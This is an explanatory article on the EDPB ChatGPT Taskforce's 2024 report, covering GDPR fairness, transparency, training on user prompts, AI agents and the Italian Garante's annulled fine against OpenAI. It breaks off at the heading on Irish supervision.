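# The EDPB's ChatGPT Taskforce report of May 2024 on fairness, transparency and data subject rights

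## The taskforce, its report and the law it applied

In May 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's data protection authorities coordinate, published its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). A taskforce of EDPB members drew up the report, which gives preliminary views on how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to ChatGPT. The American company OpenAI had launched the chatbot on 30 November 2022. The report covers the lawfulness of OpenAI's data processing, fairness, transparency, accuracy and the rights of individuals. The Irish law firm William Fry, in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, called it the EDPB's first official document on the relationship between the GDPR and artificial intelligence.

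### From Italy's ban to a joint report

At the end of March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected and had no legal basis for gathering data in bulk to train its models. OpenAI blocked Italian visitors, a step it described as voluntary. Two weeks later the Garante listed what the company would have to do to return, including naming a legal basis, according to *EU privacy watchdog sets up ChatGPT task force*, an AFP story in Khaleej Times.

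OpenAI made changes, including adding a form for requesting the removal of personal data, and the Garante allowed the service to resume in Italy. The investigation continued, according to *The Data Brief*, a newsletter from the London barristers' chambers 5 Essex Chambers. It ended in a €15 million fine, which *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) describes. An Italian court later annulled the fine.

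Germany's federal commissioner had said that Germany could follow Italy's example, and on 13 April 2023 Spain's authority said it would open a preliminary investigation. The EDPB announced its taskforce the same day (Reuters, *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force*, 2023). Its stated purpose was for the authorities to cooperate and share information about possible enforcement.

They needed a special arrangement for this because the GDPR's usual one, the one-stop-shop, did not apply. Under the one-stop-shop, a company established in the EU answers for its cross-border processing to one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision. The other authorities concerned then have four weeks to object, and the EDPB settles any remaining disagreement with a binding decision. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move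 could ward off regulatory scrutiny* contrasts this with a "free-for-all" in which every national regulator acts alone.

In 2023, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so no single data protection authority had the lead. The GDPR still applied to the company because the law covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU. Each authority could investigate on its own territory and reach its own conclusion about ChatGPT. The taskforce let the authorities share information but gave them no power to overrule one another.

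On 16 January 2024 the EDPB's members made the mandate more specific and decided to publish interim results. The EDPB text sets out three tasks:

- to exchange information about the authorities' dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement activities;
- to help coordinate what the authorities said about those activities in public;
- to identify "swiftly" the issues on which the various national cases needed a common approach.

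On 15 February 2024, OpenAI's new Irish company brought it within the one-stop-shop, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) became its lead authority. William Fry notes that investigations other authorities had already opened stayed open. The taskforce report is dated 23 May 2024, and the EDPB dates its web page for it 24 May. By then the DPC, one of the authorities behind the joint report, had primary responsibility for OpenAI.

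The new rule came up in a complaint about ChatGPT that the privacy group noyb had made to the Austrian authority. According to the case file in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the authority tried to broker a settlement on 23 May 2024 and said that if this failed, it would send the complaint to Ireland, because OpenAI had its main establishment there. noyb asked the authority not to apply the one-stop-shop. Three weeks later, the authority was still asking noyb to clarify that request.

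### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including facts on a public web page and false statements about a person. The data subject is the person the data are about. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. Processing means almost anything one can do with data, from collecting to deleting them.

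Suppose a user pastes a colleague's email into ChatGPT and asks for a polite reply. The colleague is a data subject, even if she has never used ChatGPT and never learns of the exchange. The taskforce report treats the American company OpenAI OpCo, LLC as controller for the processing behind the service, so she has rights against that company.

Article 5 lists the principles that a controller must follow:

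- **Lawfulness, fairness and transparency:** it needs a legal ground, must not treat people in ways that are unjustifiably harmful or unexpected, and must be open about what it does.
- **Purpose limitation and data minimisation:** it must collect data for specified purposes, and only as much as those purposes need.
- **Accuracy:** it must take every reasonable step to correct or delete data that are wrong.
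- **Storage limitation and security:** it must not keep data in identifiable form longer than necessary, and must protect them.
- **Accountability:** it must be able to prove all of this.

The last item matters a good deal in practice, because it puts the burden of showing compliance on OpenAI.

Article 6 offers six legal grounds for processing personal data, including consent and the performance of a contract. OpenAI could not realistically have asked everyone named on the public internet for consent, and for its training data it relied on legitimate interests, the ground in Article 6(1)(f). Under this ground, the controller must have a genuine and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary to pursue it, and the rights and interests of the data subjects must not outweigh it. The weighing takes into account what people could reasonably expect and any safeguards. The taskforce suggested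 safeguards such as excluding certain sources from collection and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. It left the national investigations to decide whether OpenAI met the conditions.

Under Article 9, a controller that processes special category data, such as data on health, beliefs or sexual life, needs one of a short list of exceptions as well as its ordinary legal ground. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly" made public. The taskforce read this exception narrowly, so a web page that mentions someone's illness is not enough to show that the patient chose to publish it.

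The GDPR also gives data subjects a set of individual rights.

| Right | Article | What it gives the data subject |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 13, 14 | A notice of who uses the data, why and for how long. Article 13 covers data collected from the person, Article 14 data from elsewhere |
| Access | 15 | A copy of the data and an account of their use |
| Rectification | 16 | Correction of inaccurate data |
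| Erasure | 17 | Deletion in certain cases, for instance when the controller no longer needs the data |
| Restriction | 18 | A halt to most uses while, for example, a dispute about accuracy is open |
| Portability | 20 | A reusable copy of data the person provided, where the legal ground is consent or contract |
| Objection | 21 | An end to processing based on legitimate interests, unless the controller has compelling grounds to continue |
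| Automated decisions | 22 | Protection, with exceptions, against decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone |

The controller must fulfil the first of these without being asked. For the others, it normally has one month to respond to a request, and may take two more if the request is complex. Because OpenAI relied on legitimate interests as its legal ground for processing training data, people can object to that processing under Article 21.

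### How a language model works, and the five stages

These rules were developed around databases, where a person's details sit in a record that someone can find and change. A large language model instead consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, split it into words and fragments of words (tokens), and train the model to predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, using example answers written by people and human ratings. When a user types a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete.

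The model can write about a person without consulting any file on them. It will probably give the right date of birth for someone who appears throughout the training text, but for someone obscure the same process may produce a date that is merely plausible. The taskforce attributed "biased or made up outputs" to this probabilistic design, and added that users are likely to take what ChatGPT produces about people as fact, as Hummel reported for Reuters.

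Models may invent details about people, but they can also memorise parts of their training text and reproduce personal details exactly. *Generative AI and data protection*, a scholarly survey, cites experiments in which researchers extracted personal and sensitive information from models, and treats this as a major privacy concern.

To apply the law to all this, the taskforce divided the processing into five stages, which the Irish law firm Philip Lee lists as follows:

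1. collection of training data, including by web scraping (the automated copying of web pages) or by reusing existing datasets;
2. pre-processing of the data, including filtering;
3. training;
4. prompts and ChatGPT's output;
5. training ChatGPT with prompts.

A village football club's web page might give the treasurer's name and telephone number. At the first stage, a program copies the page. At the second, a filter may remove the number. At the third, training on the remaining text slightly adjusts the model's parameters. At the fourth, months later, a user asks about the club and the answer names the treasurer, correctly or not. If the user's question contained gossip about him, the developer may use it to train a later model at the fifth stage.

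The treasurer only appeared on a web page, while the user has an account and can read a notice before typing, so a legal ground or form of notice that works for one may fail for the other. The five stages do not separately cover web pages that ChatGPT looks up while composing an answer, a function that has become much more prominent since the period the taskforce examined.

### How much weight the report carries

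The taskforce report has very little legal force. The EDPB can issue guidelines, formal opinions and, in disputes between authorities, decisions that bind them, but the report is none of these. It contains preliminary views and does not prejudge what each authority will find in its own investigation, as the Dutch publisher PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) points out. An authority could depart from it at any time, and so could a court, which would owe it no deference.

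The report also relied on incomplete evidence. National investigations were still running, and the taskforce said it could not yet describe their results in full. Because those investigations were confidential, it relied partly on public information about ChatGPT. The taskforce could therefore be more confident about its interpretation of the GDPR than about OpenAI's practices.

Hummel quotes the taskforce as describing its findings as a "common denominator" among the national authorities. This probably makes the report more useful than its legal status suggests, because a company can reasonably expect regulators in many countries to share the positions it takes. Omissions are harder to interpret, since the authorities may have disagreed about an issue or not yet finished investigating it. The taskforce said bluntly that a controller cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking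 the GDPR.

The national authorities seem to have taken the taskforce seriously. Several were waiting for it to finish its work and make recommendations, according to Global Relay's trade news article *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

### The questionnaire

The report's annex reproduces a common list of questions that the authorities had drafted so that they would all question OpenAI in the same way. According to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, the subjects include the legal basis for processing, transparency, security, retention periods and the rights of data subjects.

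The questions on notices concern the duties in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what OpenAI tells its users and what it tells people whose data it took from elsewhere. The questions on rights cover how someone can make a request and what OpenAI then does with it. An authority that asks such questions in a formal investigation can compel an answer, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it order a controller to supply information. The annex gives the questions without OpenAI's replies, so it shows only what regulators wanted to know. A company building a similar product may still find it useful to try to answer them.

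### From ChatGPT to AI enforcement

In January 2025 the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in Europe. On 30 January the Garante ordered the Chinese companies behind it to limit their processing of Italian users' data, as it had ordered OpenAI to do in 2023, and other authorities also looked into the matter. According to the minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), held on 11 February, the members widened the ChatGPT taskforce to cover AI enforcement in general and made it the forum for coordination on DeepSeek. The next day's press release, EDPB (2025), announced the creation of "a taskforce on AI enforcement", but its text makes clear that this was the existing group with a larger remit.

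At the same meeting, the members agreed to set up a quick response team for urgent and sensitive matters. According to the EDPB minutes, the team would coordinate closely "without entailing any limitation on the powers" of national authorities, so any authority, including Italy's, could still act alone and before the others.

The minutes and the press release contain no promise of a second report. The EDPB's more formal work on the subject is an opinion on AI models, which it adopted in December 2024 at the DPC's request. At the February meeting, one authority cited that opinion as proof that AI development and GDPR compliance are compatible in principle.

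## Who is responsible for personal data typed into ChatGPT

Two of the taskforce's five stages involve what users type: the exchange of prompts and answers, and the later training on prompts. Both can affect people who have never used ChatGPT. Suppose a team leader pastes a doctor's note explaining why a colleague will be away for six weeks into her personal ChatGPT account and asks for help reorganising the work. Some months later, OpenAI uses the conversation to train a model. The colleague doesn't know about the conversation or its use in training.

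The note concerns his health, so anyone acting as a controller for it needs an exception under Article 9 as well as an ordinary legal ground.

### The employer's part

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. If the team leader had asked ChatGPT to explain her sister's diagnosis, she would probably have had no duties under the GDPR. But she used the note for work, so the exemption does not cover her. Her employer is normally the controller at this step, since staff handle personal data on its behalf. She could become a controller herself if she used the note for her own purposes.

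The employer may well have had good grounds for keeping the note, but giving it to OpenAI is a further use that needs separate grounds. The ICO, the UK's data protection authority, similarly advised an organisation considering ChatGPT that if OpenAI acts as a controller, the organisation must identify a lawful basis for sharing personal data with it. Legitimate interests would be hard to defend here, because the team leader could have left out the name and the diagnosis and received equally useful help. It is also hard to see which Article 9 exception would cover sharing the diagnosis with a consumer chatbot.

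An employee in Ireland uploaded 32 CVs to a free AI tool, and the Data Protection Commission used the case to warn that the organisation may be liable, according to *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

If the colleague finds out about the upload, he can ask his employer how it has used his data, and he can complain to a data protection authority. The upload may count as a personal data breach. The employer must tell him about a breach that puts him at high risk, but it can do so only if it notices the breach.

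### The taskforce's argument from fairness

OpenAI decides how long to keep the personal data users type into ChatGPT and whether to train on it. The taskforce treated OpenAI as a controller and asked whether the company could still hold users responsible for what they enter. It based its answer on the principle of fairness in Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR.

The GDPR does not define fairness. The taskforce took it to rule out processing that harms people without justification, discriminates against them unlawfully, or is "unexpected or misleading" to them, as Global Relay quotes it. From this it derived a narrower rule that a company must not transfer the risks of its business to data subjects. Both ideas had already appeared in the EDPB's guidelines on data protection by design, finalised in 2020.

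As an example, the taskforce said a company would break the rule if its terms and conditions made users responsible for their chat inputs, because this would shift the duty to comply with the GDPR onto them. It reasoned that anyone who offers a chatbot to the public has to assume that people will "sooner or later" enter personal data. If those inputs become part of the model and it reveals them to other users, OpenAI remains responsible and should not argue that its rules prohibited the input.

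If a team leader typed details of a colleague's illness into ChatGPT and a later version revealed them to a stranger, OpenAI could not answer the colleague's complaint by blaming the team leader.

The taskforce noted that OpenAI had presented measures to deal with these issues. It had not yet examined them, so it made no finding that OpenAI had treated anyone unfairly.

William Fry reads the passage as effectively barring clauses that make users responsible for their inputs. That may be slightly too strong, since a company can presumably still ban uploads of stolen medical files and close the accounts of people who upload them. The taskforce objects to using such a rule as a defence against data subjects or regulators.

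OpenAI would probably be responsible for training on users' conversations even without the fairness argument. The GDPR defines a controller by what it actually decides, and a contract with users cannot change the fact that OpenAI chose to train on their conversations. Fairness matters more for the conversation itself, where the user chooses what to enter and OpenAI could say that it only did what the user asked.

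### Could the user be the controller?

The lawyers Moerel and Storm, in *Data subjects as controllers*, defend the taskforce's position on this exchange. They criticise a July 2024 discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, which argued that language models do not store personal data and that data subjects should send their requests to whoever deploys the chatbot. They argue that if the deployer were the individual user, there would be a gap in protection, because the household exemption would usually free the user from any duty to respond and the provider would have no duty either.

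The Hamburg authority may not have intended this. In its summary, the Hamburg DPA (2024) connects data subjects' rights with the input and output of the "responsible provider or deployer", which leaves room to hold OpenAI responsible for a chatbot it runs itself.

Moerel and Storm also point to social networks, where the same question arose. Users upload photographs and stories about other people, and the networks argued that those users were the controllers. In 2009 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, concluded that the networks were controllers because they supplied the means for processing the data. Ordinary users normally fell under the household exemption, but users who acted for a company or pursued commercial, political or charitable goals might not.

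The comparison shows a limit of the taskforce's argument. Moerel and Storm say that an individual has no meaningful influence on how a chatbot processes data, apart from choosing to use it. That is less convincing for an employer that decides to run its sickness records through ChatGPT. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that an organisation with a Facebook fan page shared responsibility with Facebook for visitors' data, even though Facebook had designed the whole system. Likewise, an employer can be responsible for the doctor's note alongside OpenAI.

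The rule against passing on risks protects data subjects, not companies, so OpenAI can allocate risk to business customers more freely. Its *Business terms* make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including what their staff do. The European terms for individual accounts also require a business that uses the service to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims connected with that use. These terms should not weaken the colleague's position. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, each controller involved in the same unlawful processing can be liable to him for the whole damage, and the companies can divide the compensation between themselves afterwards.

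He would still have questions for OpenAI about the original exchange. A contract can justify using the team leader's own data to answer her, but Article 6(1)(b) covers only contracts to which the data subject is a party, and he has no contract with OpenAI. The company would need another legal ground to process his data, most plausibly legitimate interests, and an Article 9 exception for the medical details. He can request access or erasure, but OpenAI would have to find his note in the team leader's account and might have to withhold part of the conversation to protect her.

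### What OpenAI's terms say about inputs

OpenAI's terms of March 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) made users responsible for "Content", meaning both inputs and outputs, and for ensuring that it broke no law. OpenAI's general *Terms of Use* of 11 December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) contained an almost identical clause, followed by a sentence in which users guaranteed that they had "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed" to provide their input. The team leader would have given this guarantee even though her colleague had given her no permission.

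OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, include both sentences. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry on a website that tracks such documents, quotes the responsibility clause and dates the last update of the European terms to 11 May 2026. OpenAI therefore still had this type of clause two years after the taskforce used it as its example of unfairness.

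This does not prove that OpenAI is breaking the law. The European terms state that they do not restrict users' statutory rights, and OpenAI might use the clause only against people who misuse the service. But an ordinary user reading it could easily conclude that she is responsible for complying with the GDPR, which is what the taskforce wanted to prevent.

### Training on the conversation

OpenAI relies on legitimate interests to train on prompts and uploaded files, as it does for web data, according to Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*. OpenAI lets users opt out of this training. The taskforce wanted OpenAI to tell users clearly about the training in any case, and considered this relevant to the balancing of interests, as The Decoder also notes.

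The opt-out has become easier to use. When OpenAI introduced it in April 2023, users who turned training off also lost their chat history. OpenAI separated the two settings a year later. Its current European terms allow it to use Content to develop and improve its services unless the user changes their account settings. OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business and Enterprise by default, according to *OpenAI GDPR Compliance*, a guide by the compliance software company iubenda. If the team leader had used one of these company accounts, the note would probably have stayed out of training without her having to do anything.

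The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft for public consultation, set out the three conditions for relying on legitimate interests. The guidelines concern scraped data, but the same conditions apply to prompts. Improving a chatbot probably qualifies as a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show. OpenAI may need real conversations to learn how people use ChatGPT, but whether it needs a named person's diagnosis is much less clear.

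An opt-out helps OpenAI with the balancing test, which weighs its interests against those of the data subject. Under Article 21, someone who objects has to rely on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling reasons. With an opt-out switch, a user doesn't have to give reasons, OpenAI can't refuse, and she can opt out before she types anything. Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models, includes an unconditional opt-out of this kind among the measures that can reduce the impact on data subjects, but does not treat it as sufficient by itself.

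In the same opinion's discussion of reasonable expectations, the EDPB observed that people may struggle to understand the many ways AI developers can use their data. It said that the information people receive is relevant, but that a controller cannot assume they expect a use merely because its privacy policy mentions it. Other relevant factors include whether the data were public, whether the person has any relationship with the controller, the nature of the service, and the context in which the controller obtained the data. For models that adapt to users' inputs, the EDPB also distinguished between personalising the service for one user and changing it for all customers.

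A user who tells ChatGPT about her allergies may expect it to take them into account in the next recipe, but she may not expect the conversation to help train a model that millions of other people use. OpenAI still has a reasonable case for training on her own data if it has told her prominently that it does so and she has left the training setting on.

For her colleague, nearly every circumstance supports the opposite conclusion. He has no relationship with OpenAI and received no notice. The information was confidential, and he gave it to his employer for an unrelated purpose. His interests count as much as hers in the balancing test, because the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines the assessment by reference to "the data subject impacted by the processing", without limiting it to users.

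The training opt-out does little for an employee described in a note that his team leader pastes into ChatGPT, because the employee does not control the setting. If the team leader turns training off, the employee benefits by chance, although OpenAI still receives the note. Another manager might paste the same note into an account with training on. If the team leader leaves training on, OpenAI cannot infer from that what the employee wants.

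OpenAI could reply that it cannot identify and contact everyone whom users mention, and that the risk to any one of them is small. This has some merit, since a controller assesses legitimate interests for types of processing and not for each sentence. If OpenAI reliably removed names and medical details before training, the balancing test could favour it. But the taskforce's argument about foreseeability applies here too. OpenAI knows that users will enter other people's secrets, so it has to design its safeguards for those people as well as for the users. Even if the balancing test favoured OpenAI, it could not rely on legitimate interests alone to process the diagnosis, because Article 9 contains no exception for them.

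Irish practice suggests one partial remedy. The Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* says people can object to LinkedIn's use of their data through a switch in their account settings or an objection form. A form could in principle serve people without an account, if they knew their data was being used. The DPC also stressed that it had neither approved LinkedIn's training nor found it compliant, so a working opt-out does not prove that a company's training is lawful. In April 2026, a DPC commissioner said the regulator could review whether AI providers were applying the balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*).

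If the colleague learns of the training only afterwards, he can still object or request erasure, but removing one note's influence from a finished model is technically difficult. The law may also change. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems warns in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that new EU proposals would make everything people have ever entered into digital systems "fair game" for AI companies.

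### When an AI agent reads the messages

So far the team leader has had to select the note and paste it. With an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, she may not need to. If she connects one to her email and asks it to plan next month's rota, it may find her colleague's message about his operation, along with thousands of messages from other people.

On 4 December 2026, after several weeks of talks with large technology companies, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) published *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*. Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data that agents or other personalised tools extracted from private messages. According to the statement, those companies have now committed not to do so. The DPC called training on private communications a serious intrusion on users and non-users and said that it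 "is not compliant with the GDPR".

The DPC said that people who write to someone who uses an agent are likely to know nothing about the agent or its possible access to their data. It also told the companies that they may not train on special category data, such as health data, unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies have promised not to use such data for training, and talks on this and other issues are continuing.

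The DPC's position goes considerably further than the taskforce's did in 2024. The taskforce accepted that OpenAI relied on legitimate interests for training on prompts and left the balancing to national investigations. The DPC has rejected training on private messages outright and has not suggested that better notices or an opt-out for the account holder would make it lawful.

The implications for the doctor's note are less clear. The colleague is just as unaware when the team leader pastes his message as when an agent retrieves it, and the content may be identical. But the DPC emphasised the "unprecedented scale" of an agent's access, and a person who pastes one message has at least chosen it. The statement does not mention pasted text. Still, it would be odd if a company had to exclude an email its agent had opened but could freely train on the same email after a user copied it into the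 chat.

The statement is not a formal decision and gives little legal reasoning that a court could examine. It names no companies, so it does not show whether OpenAI made any of the commitments. The commitments cover only training, so an agent can still read the colleague's message, store details from it and use them to complete a task. The DPC says it will take further regulatory action where necessary and continue to assess these other uses with its European counterparts. It advises individuals to learn about companies' opt-out mechanisms, which the colleague can do for his own accounts but not for the team leader's.

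## What OpenAI must tell people about the use of their data

The GDPR requires OpenAI to inform people about its use of their data, but the rules depend on whether it got the data from them or from somewhere else. For example, OpenAI may train a model on a village football club's web page that lists the treasurer's name and telephone number, and on the prompts the club's secretary enters when she uses ChatGPT to write match reports. It must inform both people, but different rules apply to the treasurer because he has never used ChatGPT and OpenAI got his data from the website.

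### Articles 13 and 14

Article 13 applies when a controller collects data directly from the person, as the law firm EM Law (2023) notes in an article on web scraping. OpenAI must tell the secretary, at the moment it collects her data, who it is, why it uses the data and on what legal ground, who else receives them, how long it keeps them and what rights she has. If it relies on legitimate interests, it must say what those interests are. Article 21 also requires OpenAI to tell her about her right to object, clearly and separately from any other information.

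Article 14 applies to the treasurer because OpenAI got his data from a source other than him. OpenAI must give him most of the same information, and also tell him what kinds of data it holds about him and where it found them. According to Fieldfisher's *Data scraping considering the privacy issues*, the notice is due no later than a month after the scraping.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR differ more in their exceptions than in the information they require. Under Article 13, a controller may leave out only information the person already has. Article 14 has several further exceptions, including one in Article 14(5)(b) for cases where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

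The taskforce applied Article 14 of the GDPR to scraping and Article 13 to conversations with ChatGPT. This leaves out people whom users mention. If a club secretary asks ChatGPT for help with a letter about a player's unpaid fees, OpenAI gets the player's data from the secretary, not from the player, so Article 14 should apply to him even though the data came through a chat.

### When a public notice is enough

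The taskforce thought it "usually not practicable or possible" to inform everyone whose data a company scrapes (Verdict). It concluded that the exemption from the duty to inform them "could apply" (Ropes & Gray, *This week in data/cyber/tech*). William Fry observes that the report gives transparency limited attention, and that companies can use the exemption only if they meet its requirements.

Contacting everyone whose data OpenAI collected would be difficult in practice. More than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a vast free archive of web pages, according to the company's statements in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). To write to everyone in those pages, OpenAI would have to identify them and find their addresses, which would mean collecting even more personal data. Under Article 11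 of the GDPR, a controller need not gather extra information just to identify people for this kind of purpose.

A controller decides whether the effort of informing people is disproportionate by comparing it with the effect on them of not being told. In its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB says the comparison should cover the dataset as a whole and take account of the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards. It also warns companies not to rely on the exemption routinely unless they are processing data for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. The law firm Slaughter and May likewise says in *Caught in the web* that developers should evaluate each dataset and not treat this as a blanket exemption.

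In the guidelines' first example, a developer collects a very large amount of text from social media and forums, going back 20 years and containing no direct identifiers, and individual notices would take disproportionate effort. In the second, a developer fine-tunes a model on two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people. It has their full names and email addresses and must inform each of them.

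The treasurer's case falls somewhere in between. His details are current and OpenAI could ring him, but his page is one of a huge number and the test applies to the whole dataset, so he probably cannot insist on a personal notice. However, the developer in the first example also excluded pages that directly identified people, as the treasurer's page does. A company that keeps such pages has a weaker claim to the exemption than the example suggests.

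*Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes a June 2024 opinion on an AI system trained on about 3,000 files of students who had applied for a disability supplement. The Danish authority wanted the applicants to receive a letter or digital mail and did not accept a website notice. This was an easier case, because it is hard to see how writing to 3,000 known applicants could be disproportionate.

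A controller that uses the exemption must also take appropriate measures to protect people, which must include publishing the information it would otherwise have sent them. The EDPB's draft says the notice should identify the sources as precisely as possible and describe the crawler, the program that collects the pages. If the developer can't list every source, it should list as many as it can, describe the types it has left out and explain why. Further measures may include pseudonymising the data, storing them for less time and publishing a risk assessment.

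The draft also recommends, as good practice, a searchable list of web addresses with the dates of collection. This would help the treasurer more than anything else in the notice, because he could look up the club's page. He would learn only that his details might be in the training data from a statement that OpenAI uses publicly available information. Developers may well resist publishing such a list, since it could also help competitors and copyright claimants.

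### Did the taskforce ask for enough?

The privacy researcher Luiza Jarovsky criticised the taskforce over legitimate interests as soon as the report came out. *EU ChatGPT Taskforce* quotes her as saying that the EDPB should either explain why that legal ground works differently for AI companies that scrape data, or make them comply with it.

The exemption from individual notice is open to the same complaint. It depends on protective measures, but the taskforce did not decide whether OpenAI had taken adequate ones.

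The best reply is that the taskforce could not decide this while national investigations were running. It said only that the exemption could apply if OpenAI met every condition, and the accountability principle requires OpenAI to prove that it does. According to Chiara, OpenAI also told the Garante that it had some measures in place, such as excluding sites with large volumes of personal data and using software to remove personal information.

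This answers the charge that the taskforce let OpenAI off. It is a weaker defence of the report as guidance, because developers then waited more than two years for the EDPB to describe an adequate public notice for scraping, and it did so only in a consultation draft.

### Telling users about training

The taskforce offered no exemption from the duty to inform users. Global Relay quotes its report as saying that they must be "clearly and demonstrably informed" that OpenAI may use their content for training, whether or not they can opt out. The difference from scraping makes sense because OpenAI is already in contact with users when they type and can easily show them a notice.

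"Demonstrably" presumably means that OpenAI must be able to prove what it told a user and when, for example by keeping dated versions of its notices and sign-up screens. "Clearly" is harder to define in general, but Italian investigators had to decide what it meant for a real privacy policy.

### The Italian decision

Three of the nine conditions that the Garante set in April 2023 for ChatGPT's return concerned what OpenAI told people. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training, addressed to both users and non-users. It had to let people read its privacy policy before they registered. By 15 May, it also had to run a campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling people that it had probably collected their data. The Garante wanted to agree the campaign's content with OpenAI beforehand.

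The campaign was the condition most likely to reach someone like the treasurer, who has no reason to visit OpenAI's website. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had placed notices in two newspapers and that *La Repubblica* had interviewed OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati. It also proposed an educational video. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it. It later said that OpenAI's plans for newspapers and television fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended public.

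In Decision No. 755 of 2 November 2024, the Garante assessed the privacy policy in force on 30 March 2023, the date of its original order. The policy was available only in English, although the service accepted teenagers, and people signing up could not read it before entering their data. The Garante also found that the policy gave users no information about training.

OpenAI disagreed. Its privacy policy said that it used personal data to improve and develop its services and to conduct research. A pop-up warned users that AI trainers might review their conversations to improve the company's systems, and two help pages gave more information. The Garante replied that almost every online service claims to use data for improvement, so an ordinary reader would not connect "improvement" with training a generative model. It welcomed pop-ups and help pages as additions to a privacy policy but did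 not accept them as substitutes.

The Garante's reasoning gives some idea of what the taskforce's word "clearly" requires in practice. A company that trains on conversations should say so in its main notice, using the word "training" or an equally specific term. The Garante also criticised the policy for listing all the types of data and then all the purposes, which left readers unable to tell which data served which purpose.

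Non-users had received no notice. In its defence, OpenAI cited more than 170 posts, research papers and other publications since 2016, including detailed accounts of how it had trained earlier models on public internet data. The Garante questioned why anyone outside the field would have read them. It added that this defence was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it had not expected ChatGPT to be so popular, because a specialised research company could hardly have expected the general public to follow its papers.

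This part of the Garante's decision has a legal weakness. It partly concerned data from the web, which the taskforce says Article 14 governs, but the Garante found breaches of Articles 12 and 13 and of the general transparency principle in Article 5, not of Article 14. The Article 5 finding may fill the gap, since the Garante treated the principle as broader than the specific duties. But OpenAI could argue that the Garante applied the wrong article and ignored the exemption in Article 14(5), which OpenAI did cite when it went to court.

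The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for these violations and four others. OpenAI had not reported a data breach to the Garante, had not shown that it chose a legal basis for training before starting it, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not carried out the 2023 campaign as ordered. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign across all the main Italian media, with content it would approve in advance.

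### The Court of Rome annuls the decision

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds before the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, the city's court of first instance. Filing the case automatically suspended the campaign order, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision on the first ground, that the Garante had no power to take it. It did not examine the other nine grounds, which included OpenAI's arguments about transparency.

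The central question in the dispute was whether the one-stop-shop applied to a case already under way. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024. On 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment, and the Garante issued its decision almost nine months later.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before 15 February. It treated the failures in the privacy policy as complete on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched. It accepted that the Irish DPC should handle continuing breaches, and had sent it the file on whether legitimate interests could justify the training.

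The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that move to the EU, or set up there, during an investigation. According to that opinion, the authority must transfer any pending case to the new lead authority, and only a final decision fixes which authority is competent. The Garante pointed out that the opinion dealt with continuing breaches. The court replied that the opinion used the word "mainly", which did not exclude completed breaches.

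The court also saw practical problems with the Garante's distinction. An authority would have to decide whether a breach had ended before knowing whether it had jurisdiction over the breach, and one company's conduct could be split among several regulators. The court noted that this had happened here, and that other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

The judgment is open to criticism. The Garante had begun its proceedings lawfully and was judging conduct from before the Irish company was recognised, yet OpenAI's move ended the case. Another company facing a national fine could conclude that a similar move would end its own case. The court also gave great weight to an opinion it described as soft law, and it did not ask the EU's Court of Justice to settle the point.

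Still, its reading fits the opinion well, and transferring the case does not clear OpenAI. Ireland can use the evidence that Italy collected. The main drawback is delay. Almost three years after the first Italian order, the judgment left open whether OpenAI's original notices were lawful and whether it could rely on Article 14(5)(b), and OpenAI never had to run the six-month campaign.

### Irish supervision

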